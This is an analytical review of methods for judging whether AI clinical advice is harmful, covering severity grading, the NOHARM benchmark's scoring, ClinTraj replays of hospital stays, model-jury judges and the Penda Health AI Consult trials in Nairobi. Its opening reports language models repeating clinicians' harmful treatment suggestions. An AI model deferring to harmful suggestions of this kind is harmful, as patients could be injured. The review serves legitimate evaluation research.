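Grading how dangerous advice is would be more informative than dividing it into two classes. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used such grades in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, but they tested whether language models repeat a clinician's harmful suggestions, rather than whether clinicians recognise a model's. Expert clinicians graded the harmful next steps from mild to potentially fatal. In 14 of the 21 model configurations, the models repeated the suggestions less often as the severity rose. For example, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 59% of the mild ones and 26% of the potentially fatal ones.

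Researchers could run a similar experiment with doctors, increasing a norepinephrine dose in steps and recording how many doctors stop it at each step. This would show how quickly opinion shifts between doses nearly everyone accepts and doses nearly everyone rejects. If it shifted gradually, any single cut-off for "unsafe" would be hard to defend.

### Good advice that looks dangerous

A system meant to treat sepsis better than doctors do must sometimes recommend something doctors wouldn't. Some of its unusual doses may be improvements and others dangerous, and a doctor at the bedside may be unable to tell which. Festor and colleagues raise this objection to their own labels and call it the "mysterious oracle dilemma". They accept that a dose that looks too high or too low for the average patient could be right for a particular one.

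Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations that look extreme, of which 60 would harm the patient and 40 would do better than usual care. If doctors can't tell them apart and stop 83% of both, they prevent about 50 harmful treatments and block about 33 good ones. An evaluator who labels all 100 unsafe would count all 83 as successes, including the good treatments that were blocked. The simulation couldn't reveal this mistake, because the researchers invented the advice and the mannequins had no outcomes that could show it was right.

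In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how physicians use AI information in treating sepsis, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) say that some treatment decisions are better than others, but that the person deciding can't necessarily know which at the time. They also say that hospitals haven't adopted any of the systems that recommend sepsis treatments, partly because the advice conflicts with experts' current strategies. This conflict could mean that either the systems or the experts are wrong.

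Festor and colleagues want clinicians to think critically and filter out harmful recommendations. This should work for the extreme errors in their experiment, but it is much less promising for advice whose benefit depends on a pattern in thousands of records that no doctor has seen. The doctors in the experiment didn't go back to the patient's data when the advice looked wrong, so they probably wouldn't investigate a strange dose long enough to discover that it was right.

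They suggest that researchers who need labels get them from legal documents that indicate which decisions could make a doctor liable, or from panels of experienced specialists. Using liability means the researchers don't set the standard themselves, but it tends to favour whatever doctors already do. Nagendran and colleagues note that a doctor who wrongly distrusts an AI system falls back on standard care, which is less dangerous "at least from a medico-legal standpoint". The patient may still lose a better treatment.

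The law on AI advice may also be too unsettled to provide clear labels. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested simulated AI support for emergency decisions about injured children. The 35 clinicians made more correct decisions when they received AI information and recommendations than when they had no AI support, even though some recommendations were deliberately wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues still call for clear policies on who is responsible when clinicians use such tools.

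Expert panels can catch extreme doses, but they share the assumptions of their time. A panel that followed the 2021 sepsis guideline would have objected to blood pressure targets that the 2026 guideline suggests for older patients. Evaluators should therefore date a panel's labels, and they need a separate category for advice that most doctors would stop but nobody has tested. Hospitals could withhold such advice from patients until it has been tested in a trial, without recording it as a known danger.

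## Expert ratings of every plausible action

Experts who disagree about the best treatment can still score every treatment that a doctor might consider. For the 70 kg patient with sepsis, a panel could score each of the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Several might score well, the most extreme would score badly, and the panel could mark the rest as uncertain. An evaluator could then judge any recommendation without naming one correct dose. The scores would also cover ordinary doses, which the four rules for dangerous doses leave out.

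Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, use this approach to test medical advice from language models. Their benchmark, NOHARM, covers outpatient questions instead of intensive care, but allows several acceptable answers to the same case. They released it in December 2025 and revised it heavily in July 2026.

### The rating scale

The scores come from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which the RAND Corporation and UCLA developed in the 1980s. Each expert rates each action from 1 to 9 by how its expected benefits compare with its expected harms, ignoring cost. A score of 7 to 9 means doctors should take the action, 4 to 6 means it is uncertain whether they should, and 1 to 3 means they shouldn't. Experts traditionally rate each action twice, first alone and then after a discussion, and don't have to agree. In NOHARM, three physicians rated each action without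 seeing one another's scores, and Wu and colleagues describe no discussion round.

The uncertain band makes the method useful when there is no gold standard. The two sepsis guidelines differ on whether 1.5 or 2.5 litres is an acceptable first volume of fluid for a 70 kg patient. A panel could rate both volumes 5 or 6, and an evaluator would then count neither as an error.

An appropriateness score doesn't show how badly a patient could be hurt, so NOHARM combines it with severity levels from the WHO's patient-safety classification. Roughly, mild harm is minor or brief and needs little treatment. Moderate harm needs further treatment, prolongs a hospital stay or causes a lasting loss of function. Severe harm needs life-saving treatment, shortens life or leaves a major permanent disability. The further a score is from 5, the more severe the potential harm:

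| Score | What counts as an error | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Nothing | – |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe |

To give a 9, an expert has to judge what could happen to such a patient without the action. This resembles the counterfactual definition of harm, but the expert judges in advance, without needing to know how any particular patient fared.

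Using one number for both questions loses some information. An expert who is certain that an action is right but thinks it matters little would have to give it a 7. Another who thinks an action could matter a great deal but doubts that it works might also give it a 7. Similarly, a small chance of death and a near-certain minor injury can get the same score, because each rater has to combine probability and severity into one number.

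### From 100 consultations to 4,249 options

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist, who replies after reading the patient's record. The researchers began with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that dated from after 2023 and had a specialist's reply. Three physicians sampled these and picked 149 candidates. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, with details altered to protect patients' identities. Specialists reviewed every case and its recommendations, and a single rejection excluded the case. In 61% of cases, the review led to small changes in the recommendations or added missing details.

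Each case also has ten variants. A language model proposed 20 changes to the case, such as an extra illness in the patient's history, and specialists chose ten that shouldn't affect the advice. Every system did worse on these variants, so irrelevant details influenced their recommendations.

The 1,000 variants provide much less information than 1,000 new patients would, because results for different versions of one case are strongly correlated (an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 to 0.85). The 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent cases, using the standard formula 1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation). Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals.

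To list the possible actions, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case. This produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician merged the duplicates with help from two of the models, which left 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. They include tests, drugs, procedures, referrals and advice to the patient. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, then gave each option three ratings, for a total of 12,747.

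The raters could also mark two actions as alternatives, such as two antibiotics that would work equally well, so that a system that recommends one is not penalized for leaving out the other. They could record that one action depends on another or rules it out.

Systems answer in ordinary prose. One language model picks out the actions in each answer and matches them to the list, and another checks the result. On 1,410 test labels, this automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78).

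### Scoring one case

In an invented case, a doctor asks about a 62-year-old man with anaemia caused by a lack of iron. A bowel cancer that bleeds slowly could be the cause, so the panel gives colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, a 9. NOHARM gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24:

| Option | Panel's score | Weight | Does the system recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
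| Refer for colonoscopy | 9 | 24 | Yes |
| Start iron tablets | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Test for coeliac disease | 8 | 8 | No |
| Explain how to take the tablets | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Order a CT scan | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Give a blood transfusion | 2 | 8 | No |

Precision is the share of the system's recommendations, by weight, that the panel considers appropriate. The appropriate ones weigh 24 + 8 + 1 = 33 and the CT scan weighs 1, so precision is 33/34, or 97%. Recall is the share of all appropriate actions, by weight, that the system recommends. The missing coeliac test brings the total to 41, so recall is 33/41, or 80%. The main score, F1, combines the two:

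F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 88%.

Suppose another system recommends the iron tablets, the explanation and the coeliac test but omits the colonoscopy. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 17/41 and its F1 would be 59%. NOHARM instead gives it zero, because any severe error reduces the score for the whole case to zero. The omission counts as an error even if the man doesn't have cancer and comes to no harm from it, because nobody could have known that without a colonoscopy.

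A system earns half credit for actions it only partly covers, and its recall falls if its answer is longer than the longest reference answer derived from the experts.

The researchers tried many combinations of weights and chose one that kept the ranking of systems stable, rather than judging how bad each harm is. This makes the ranking less sensitive to small changes in the weights, but it is no reason to think that three moderate injuries are as bad as one severe one. The choice of weights matters more for interpreting a score than for ranking systems. Removing the zero for severe errors and the length adjustment barely changes the order (a rank correlation of 0.99).

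The formula is lenient towards unnecessary tests. Each uncertain action has a weight of one-third, so six have a total weight of 2. A system in the example that recommended all four appropriate actions and six uncertain tests would have a precision of 41/43 and an F1 of 98%, before any deduction for length. Wu and colleagues, who told raters to ignore cost, say that many wasteful actions fall in the uncertain band. The waste could be large. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those of physicians. Unneeded tests can also injure patients, for example when a harmless finding leads to a biopsy.

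### When all three experts must say "severe"

NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three raters put it in the severe tier; otherwise, the error drops to a lower tier. If the ratings for colonoscopy had been 9, 9 and 8, leaving it out would have been a moderate error with a weight of 8 instead of 24, and the second system would have scored above zero.

Requiring all three experts to give an action a 9 can remove many errors from the severe count. Suppose each expert independently gives a critical action a 9 with a probability of 80%, and an 8 otherwise. All three would give it a 9 only 51% of the time (0.8³), so about half of the critical actions would count as moderate. If two votes out of three were enough, about 90% would count as severe. Unanimity is probably more common in practice, because experts tend to be swayed by the same features of a case. Still, a majority rule could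 only raise the published rates of severe harm.

The panel's high agreement is mostly about whether to take an action and much less about how dangerous it would be to leave it out. Among options that the panel considered appropriate or inappropriate, 95.5% had three ratings within two points of each other, compared with the 19% expected if three people chose scores at random. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 also meet this criterion, even though the experts disagree about whether the potential harm is mild or severe, a 24-fold difference in weight.

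### How the systems did

Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and focused on 20 of them, along with four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases in which following the advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. AMBOSS, which sells one of the clinical tools, LiSA, says LiSA had the 2.9% rate. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

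These rates may be too favourable for some products in everyday use. The researchers ran the main tests through programming interfaces. When they tried a subset of the cases by hand in the products themselves, the scores were lower in every available comparison, although they ran the two sets of tests on different dates.

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser, "Do Nothing", that never recommends any action. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. It can only make errors of omission, so leaving something out could cause severe harm in those 37% of cases. In the other 63%, only a dangerous recommendation could count as a severe error.

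If all of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a critical action in about two-thirds of the cases that required one (24.6% out of 37%). For the best system, the figure would be about 8%. The true figures are probably a little lower, because omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors across the systems, but not all.

An evaluator who looked only for dangerous recommendations would therefore have missed more than four-fifths of the severe errors. Agent X, from the earlier comparison, had the same pattern. A system can look harmless because everything it suggests is sensible, yet omit the test the patient needs.

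Some of these omissions may come from the test itself. The general-purpose models scored higher when the researchers gave them a sample answer that encouraged completeness, while the clinical tools' scores fell. Some of what looks like poor medical judgement may therefore be a model answering a short question briefly. The automatic grader can also count an action as missing when the answer only implies it. A doctor reading "refer urgently to gastroenterology" for the man with anaemia would expect a colonoscopy to follow, but the grader might not credit it.

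"Do Nothing" is also an easy baseline to beat. Wu and colleagues use it to argue, correctly, that leaving things as they are can harm patients too. But a doctor who writes to a specialist already has some plan and would normally get a reply, so a more relevant baseline is the plan the doctor would have made without AI.

### The randomised study

Wu and colleagues made that comparison with 101 American physicians, mostly from internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases, they could use ordinary references but no AI. For another two, they could chat with GPT-5.4, the strongest model at the time under the study's prompt. For the other two, they could use anything they liked. The automatic grader scored the 202 plans from each condition in the same way as the models' answers. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and adjusted for differences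 between physicians and between cases.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't (adjusted P < 0.05). Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. The main outcome was the F1 score on written plans that nobody used to treat patients, so the study is evidence only of better plans as the panel defines them.

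The gap was larger between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't (P < 0.001), but this comparison was not randomised. More skilled physicians may be keener to use AI, or physicians may use it for particular kinds of case. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the comparison as exploratory.

Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose in the free-choice condition were associated with better scores. OpenEvidence (2026), which sells a medical AI product, reports that physicians used its product for 22.3% of the plans in that condition, compared with 19.8% for all other outside chatbots combined. The company presents this as a sign of trust, but how often physicians use a tool is weak evidence of its safety.

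Many physicians engaged with the AI only briefly, averaging 1.8 exchanges in the cases where they used it. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Wu and colleagues calculate that the physicians' plans, with these actions added, would have outperformed both the original plans and the AI's. This is a best case, because it adds only suggestions that the panel rated as valuable, whereas a practicing physician sees good and bad suggestions together without the panel's ratings.

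The scoring probably also favours the models over the physicians. The list of options came from language models, so a physician's good idea could be missing from it and receive no credit. Physicians also tend to write short notes that leave out obvious steps, expecting colleagues to fill them in, and the grader may record these as omissions. The finding that models outscored physicians is therefore less secure than the finding that AI helped physicians, because the latter compares each physician with themselves. Even there, some of the gain may come from physicians writing out steps they would have taken anyway.

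### What changed after December 2025

The earlier version of NOHARM compared the models with only ten physicians on a subset of the cases. These physicians scored below the best model on safety and below the average model on completeness. The randomised study is a clear improvement because it included ten times as many physicians and directly tested whether AI helps them.

The earlier version also used different metrics, with separate scores for Safety, Completeness and Restraint. Restraint, like precision, rewarded systems for avoiding unnecessary or harmful actions. Mild, moderate and severe harms had weights of 1, 5 and 25, so a moderate harm counted a fifth as much as a severe one, compared with a third now. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, even for the same model.

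Separate scores made it easier to see that systems with middling Restraint were generally the safest, because the most cautious systems left out important actions and the least cautious recommended harmful ones. Prompting GPT-5 to recommend more raised its Safety score, but the same kind of prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. Telling every system to be more thorough would therefore make some less safe.

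The earlier version also reported a "number needed to harm", which is easy to misread. In medicine, this number is normally the reciprocal of the difference in risk between two treatments. In FEAST, rapid infusions raised the death rate by 3.2 percentage points, or one extra death for about every 31 children infused (1/0.032). NOHARM's number was the reciprocal of a system's rate of potential severe harm, without subtracting the rate under any alternative.

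Applied to the current results, that calculation gives the worst system a number needed to harm of about 4 (1/0.246). This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that using the system severely injures one patient in four. Using it reduces the share of cases with potential for severe harm by 12.4 percentage points compared with "Do Nothing", which would have a number of 2.7. The rate also counts errors, most of which may never injure anyone. If one in ten men with this kind of anaemia had bowel cancer, ten forgotten colonoscopies would delay about one cancer diagnosis. The July version reports percentages of cases, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events.

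### Where the panel can be wrong

Three experts can agree and still be wrong. Before the FEAST trial found that rapid fluid infusions harmed severely ill children with fever and poor circulation, many doctors would have given this treatment a high score. If all three experts had done so, withholding it would have counted as a severe error.

NOHARM's panel also agreed partly because of how the researchers chose the cases. Specialists had to approve every case and its recommendations before it entered the benchmark, which is sensible quality control but tends to exclude the questions on which specialists disagree most. The 95.5% agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much a panel would agree about fluid in sepsis, where many more options would probably fall in the uncertain band.

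Wu and colleagues accept that the ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres. A specialist there may consider a prompt referral essential because patients can get one within days. In a rural clinic where the wait is six months, a good plan might rely more on treatment the local doctor can start at once. The panel could rate that plan poorly even though it is realistic for the clinic. Where possible, the researchers assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case. This reduces the influence of any one hospital's habits, but not of habits that academic hospitals share.

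Another limitation is that the scores cover only actions on the list of options. If none of the eight models suggested an action, it may be missing from the list, and omitting it then doesn't lower a system's score. Nor does recommending a dangerous action that is missing from the list, because precision covers only recommendations that match an option. The researchers reduced this risk by asking several models for bad ideas as well as good ones. But newer models may make mistakes that the older ones didn't suggest, and catching these would require updating the list and collecting new ratings.

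A more basic difficulty is that raters judge actions largely one at a time. Two drugs can each be appropriate and still be dangerous together. Raters could mark such conflicts, but a case with 42 options has 861 possible pairs, not counting combinations of three. How serious an omission is also depends on the rest of the plan. Failing to order a colonoscopy is much less serious if the system refers the patient to a specialist who will order one. Wu and colleagues say that the links they draw between options simplify the dependencies of real care.

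Sepsis makes this harder because fluid and vasopressors partly substitute for each other, so a panel would have to rate combinations of doses, like the AI Clinician's 25 actions. Collecting three ratings for each action in each of the AI Clinician's 750 states would take 56,250 ratings, more than four times NOHARM's total, and each state would still group patients who might need different doses. A panel could instead rate a sample of real decision points, but it would need to know each patient's earlier doses, since another litre of fluid may be reasonable after two litres but dangerous after eight.

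## Judging each decision on what was known at the time

A panel that rates real treatment decisions usually works from the records of patients whose illness has already run its course. Reviewers who know the outcome may show hindsight bias, judging a decision by facts that nobody had when it was made. Reviewers also disagree with one another, so the share of decisions rated unsafe can depend on who reviews them. Medical reviews had both problems long before they covered AI systems.

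Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 cases in which patients had been injured under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and 112 anaesthetists judged the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The doctors' actions and the information they had were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the outcome alone.

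Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked 14 trained internists to review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. The internists rated about 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but the reliability of these ratings was only 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 is perfect consistency. The internists estimated that 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best care. The estimate fell to 0.5% when Hayward and Hofer counted only patients who would have lived another three months in good cognitive health and adjusted for the ratings' low reliability.

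### Replaying a hospital stay

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, try to limit hindsight by replaying each patient's stay one step at a time. Their method, ClinTraj, sets a decision point at admission and on each later day that brings new results. At each point, an AI system receives the findings available by then and its own earlier decisions, then recommends tests, treatment and whether the patient should go home. It never sees the treating doctors' opinions or plans. If the record doesn't make clear when a result arrived, the researchers release it on the latest plausible day, so that any timing mistake gives the AI the result too late rather than too early.

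The 300 cases come from three sources. A Chinese teaching hospital supplied 96 heart patients, and another 96 came from MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston records used for the AI Clinician. The other 108 are teaching cases from several specialties in ASCENT, a public benchmark. Seven AI systems worked through the Chinese cases, and four of the seven also worked through the other two sets.

A replay can't show where the AI's own choices would have led. If the system orders a scan that the real doctors never ordered, no result appears. If it omits a drug that the real doctors gave, the drug still appears in the record at the next step, and the patient responds as if the system had prescribed it.

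Each decision gets two scores. Clinical validity is scored 2 (acceptable), 1 (suboptimal but defensible) or 0 (unacceptable). Potential harm is scored from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and a decision with a harm score of 2 or 3 is "potentially unsafe". Most decisions contain several tests and treatments, so a decision takes the validity score of its worst part and the harm score of its most dangerous part or omission. The validity score doesn't determine the harm score, since a pointless blood test may be unacceptable but nearly harmless, and a defensible treatment may still be dangerous.

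A language model, the judge, scores every decision, and clinicians score a sample to correct the judge's rates. All of them know the patient's final diagnosis, because it can reveal a danger that everyone missed during the stay. The judge's instructions contain four rules to stop this knowledge from making it too harsh:

- judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it
- accept any clinically defensible alternative
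- don't penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it
- score harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient

Telling raters to ignore something they know may not work. Every rater knew the diagnosis, so the design can't show how much that knowledge affected the scores. A stronger protection is that the clinicians see the evidence in order and can't change an earlier score after reading later results. A diagnosis also reveals less than the outcomes in the anaesthesia experiment did; all the MIMIC-IV patients, for instance, survived.

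### Right diagnosis, unsafe decisions

Chen and colleagues looked at the replayed stays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis and asked how many contained at least one bad decision along the way:

| Source | Stays with a potentially unsafe decision | Stays with an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 24.3% |

The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 67% for the Chinese hospital. But strong systems have the problem too. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, and 35.2% of those stays still included a potentially unsafe decision. As in NOHARM's single consultations, the most common failure was an omission. Omitting a time-critical action made up 42% of the failures that clinicians identified in the Chinese cases, and settling on a diagnosis too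 early made up 15%.

Of the correctly diagnosed Chinese stays, 55.2% included a potentially unsafe decision and 24.8% included an unacceptable one. In at least 30% of these stays, therefore, a decision was potentially unsafe although the raters found every decision at least defensible. The ratings can differ in this way because an appropriateness rating subtracts the expected benefit from the harm and the harm score does not. For a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure, giving more fluid, starting a vasopressor and waiting can each cause moderate harm, so a strict rater could mark all three as potentially unsafe. An evaluator looking for bad decisions would do better to count those that are both unacceptable and potentially unsafe. At most 24.8% of the correctly diagnosed Chinese stays included such a decision.

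The audit covers only AI systems, so it can't show whether the doctors who treated these patients made fewer potentially unsafe decisions.

An AI system can also use hindsight if it is shown later findings. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues gave five systems the complete set of findings from the start and asked what they would do at each earlier point. The judge found that about half of the decisions before the last one relied openly on results that didn't exist yet. The share of acceptable final diagnoses was about the same as in the step-by-step run (77.8%, compared with 77.4%), but the share of stays with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. These figures are the judge's, without correction by clinicians. A benchmark that shows a system the whole record and scores only its diagnosis would not detect these unacceptable decisions.

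### Why longer stays look more dangerous

The chance of at least one unsafe decision grows with the number of decisions. If each decision is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a stay of n decisions contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 16%, it grows like this:

| Decisions in the stay | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unsafe | 16% | 29% | 50% | 75% | 96% |

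Over the 18 decisions in three days of sepsis treatment, a system that was right 84% of the time would make at least one unsafe decision for nearly every patient.

The number of decisions per case may explain most of the difference between MIMIC-IV and ASCENT. Not counting the final decision, the MIMIC-IV stays had an average of 4.8 decisions and the ASCENT cases 1.7. If every decision had an independent 26% chance of being potentially unsafe, about 76% of the MIMIC-IV stays and 39% of the ASCENT cases would contain at least one potentially unsafe decision. Chen and colleagues report almost exactly these percentages. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the systems were about equally unsafe per decision in both sets.

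Chen and colleagues argue that their rates of potentially unsafe decisions don't depend on length, because 40.5% of correctly diagnosed Chinese stays already had such a decision within the first two steps. This shows that these decisions often occur early, but counting the remaining steps raises the figure to 55.2%, so length still affects the rates.

Real mistakes aren't independent, because a system that misreads a patient at admission may make related mistakes for days. The same number of unsafe decisions then affects fewer patients. The rate per stay is useful to a patient who wants to know the chance of a safe stay, but the rate per decision is better for comparing systems or hospitals. Across all the Chinese cases, the rate per decision was 23% at admission and 29% at the last decision before discharge.

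### Corrections that bring new risks

If an AI system makes an unsafe decision, a doctor may catch it and tell the system so. Chen and colleagues tested what happens next. They stopped each replay at the system's first error, as identified by the judge, then continued it from the same point with different feedback. Clinicians rated 150 of these errors and what followed:

| Feedback | Error gone at the next step | New potentially unsafe problem within two steps |
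|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Rejection only ("reconsider") | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Correction with reasons | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a recommendation without explaining why was hardly better than giving no feedback. This matters for designs like the one in the simulated sepsis ward, where doctors could stop a dose. Stopping it protects the patient for that hour, but unless the doctor also explains what was wrong, the system will probably recommend something similar an hour later.

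Explained corrections fixed most errors, but 30.2% of these corrections were followed by a new and unrelated risk. That rate was 10.5 percentage points higher than after a rejection (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of the corrected cases had the error fixed, a defensible next decision and no new potentially unsafe problem within two steps.

Chen and colleagues suggest that systems keep following a correction after new results have made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction and 13% after a rejection. This fits their explanation but leaves most of the new problems unexplained. A simpler possible explanation is that a system has more chances to make a new mistake when it rewrites its plan than when it repeats the old one.

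The clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150 original errors, so the systems often received corrections for decisions that may have been fine. These unconfirmed errors don't explain the new risks, however, because the difference between correction and rejection was about the same, at 11 points, among the confirmed errors alone.

### Who decides what is harmful

ClinTraj's rates depend on clinicians who often disagreed. Three of a pool of ten scored each sampled decision independently, and the median became the reference score. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with kappa and a similar statistic (0 is chance, 1 is perfect):

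| Question | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between judge and reference |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final diagnosis acceptable? | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Is the decision clinically valid? | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| How much harm could it do? | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The two columns use slightly different statistics, but the order is the same in both. Agreement is highest on the diagnosis, where the record contains an answer, and lowest on potential harm.

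In a pilot, all ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions. Their agreement was 0.16 on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm and 0.04, barely above chance, on whether it was unacceptable. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement because the judge had flagged all 50 decisions as errors. Measures of this kind tend to be low when the cases are similar, since few of them are easy to agree on.

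Because the clinicians disagreed so much, the rule for combining their scores affects the result. ClinTraj uses the median, so a decision counts as potentially unsafe if two of three clinicians rate it that way. This is a looser rule than NOHARM's, which required all the clinicians to agree that an error was severe.

When the three scores were far apart, or a clinician formally disputed an important decision, one of three senior physicians decided. This happened for 23% of decisions. The senior physicians didn't know the judge's scores, but they were members of the research team who had defined the rating criteria. Outside physicians might have settled these cases differently.

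The judge was much harsher than the clinicians. It rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the reference scores, and the clinicians gave a lower score to 71% of the decisions it called severe. The researchers therefore used the clinicians' sample to correct the judge's totals. Suppose the judge flags 800 of 1,000 stays. Clinicians review 80 of the flagged stays and confirm 48 (60%), then review 20 of the others and find an unsafe decision in 4 (20%). The corrected rate is

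(800 × 0.60 + 200 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 52%.

This corrects for both false alarms and missed dangers, provided the sample is random within each group. It can't correct for anything the clinicians all overlook.

The instructions may explain why the raters disagree about harm. A rater has to imagine what would follow from a decision, judge whether that is "credible", and decide how long a missing action can wait before the delay becomes dangerous. The scale doesn't set a minimum probability, so one rater may call a 1% risk of death severe while another thinks it too remote to count. The judge also works from a list of possible errors for each disease, with suggested harm levels. Like NOHARM's grader, it may count a routine step as forgotten because the answer doesn't mention it.

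The share of stays found to contain a potentially unsafe decision depends on the judge. On a subset of the Chinese stays, the main judge found such a decision in 98.0% of those with an acceptable diagnosis, while GPT-6.1 Sol found one in 74.5%. On a slightly different set, the rates were 96.8% for the main judge and 60.0% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

### A jury of models

One response is to use several judges. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) have five language models score each medical answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, privacy and needless cost. They take the median of the five scores for each kind and call the answer "Critical" if any median reaches 0.4. Ministral-14B answered 3,000 questions from three medical benchmarks. The jury rated 13.4% of the answers Critical on MedQA, a set of American licensing-exam questions, but only 2.9% on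 PubMedQA, which asks about research findings.

Some jurors consistently scored certain harms much higher or lower than the jury as a whole. Gemma 3's scores for social harm were about twice the jury's average, and Nemotron's scores for privacy were similarly high. Qwen's scores for false information were less than half the average. Using the median is a sensible remedy, because one or two extreme jurors can't move it far. A jury might also have been less harsh than ClinTraj's main judge, given how much the other two judges differed from it.

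But a median removes only errors that the jurors don't share. If all five treat an unmentioned routine step as a dangerous omission, the median score will contain the same error. Ministral-14B was also one of the jurors, so it helped to judge its own answers. The threshold of 0.4 needs a justification from outside the jury, because agreement among the models can't show how much risk is acceptable. The ClinTraj judge needed clinicians for the same reason, even though agreement among those clinicians was poor.

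### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

All these ratings concern decisions on paper. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, an AI system in use at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but aren't physicians. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes as they are written. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark means optional advice, and a red mark means an alert that the officer must read before going on. The officer makes the final decision.

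Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study included the records of nearly 40,000 patients seen by officers in both groups over eleven weeks. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented 7.2 treatment errors per hundred visits. If that is a 13% reduction, the physician raters must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Yet when Penda telephoned patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those treated without it said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those treated with it. That difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than two in five patients answered. Most of what the raters called errors evidently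 didn't stop patients from recovering, at least in the short run.

The raters also saw only the notes. An officer might examine a child's ears but forget to write it down until an alert prompts them. The raters would then see better care, although the child received the same examination. Errors in taking the patient's history, which depend heavily on what gets written down, fell the most, by 32%. Some of the improvement in diagnosis and treatment ratings may also come from more complete notes.

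OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% by the physicians' ratings and 22% by those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, so a company that used only model ratings would have reported a considerably larger benefit.

### When ratings improve and outcomes don't

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, later ran a randomised trial of nearly the same tool in 16 Penda clinics, with patients' outcomes as the main measure. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and looked for treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

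After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw result pointed in the opposite direction, and neither result establishes a benefit. They probably differ because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

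The ratings again favoured AI Consult. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. The odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher.

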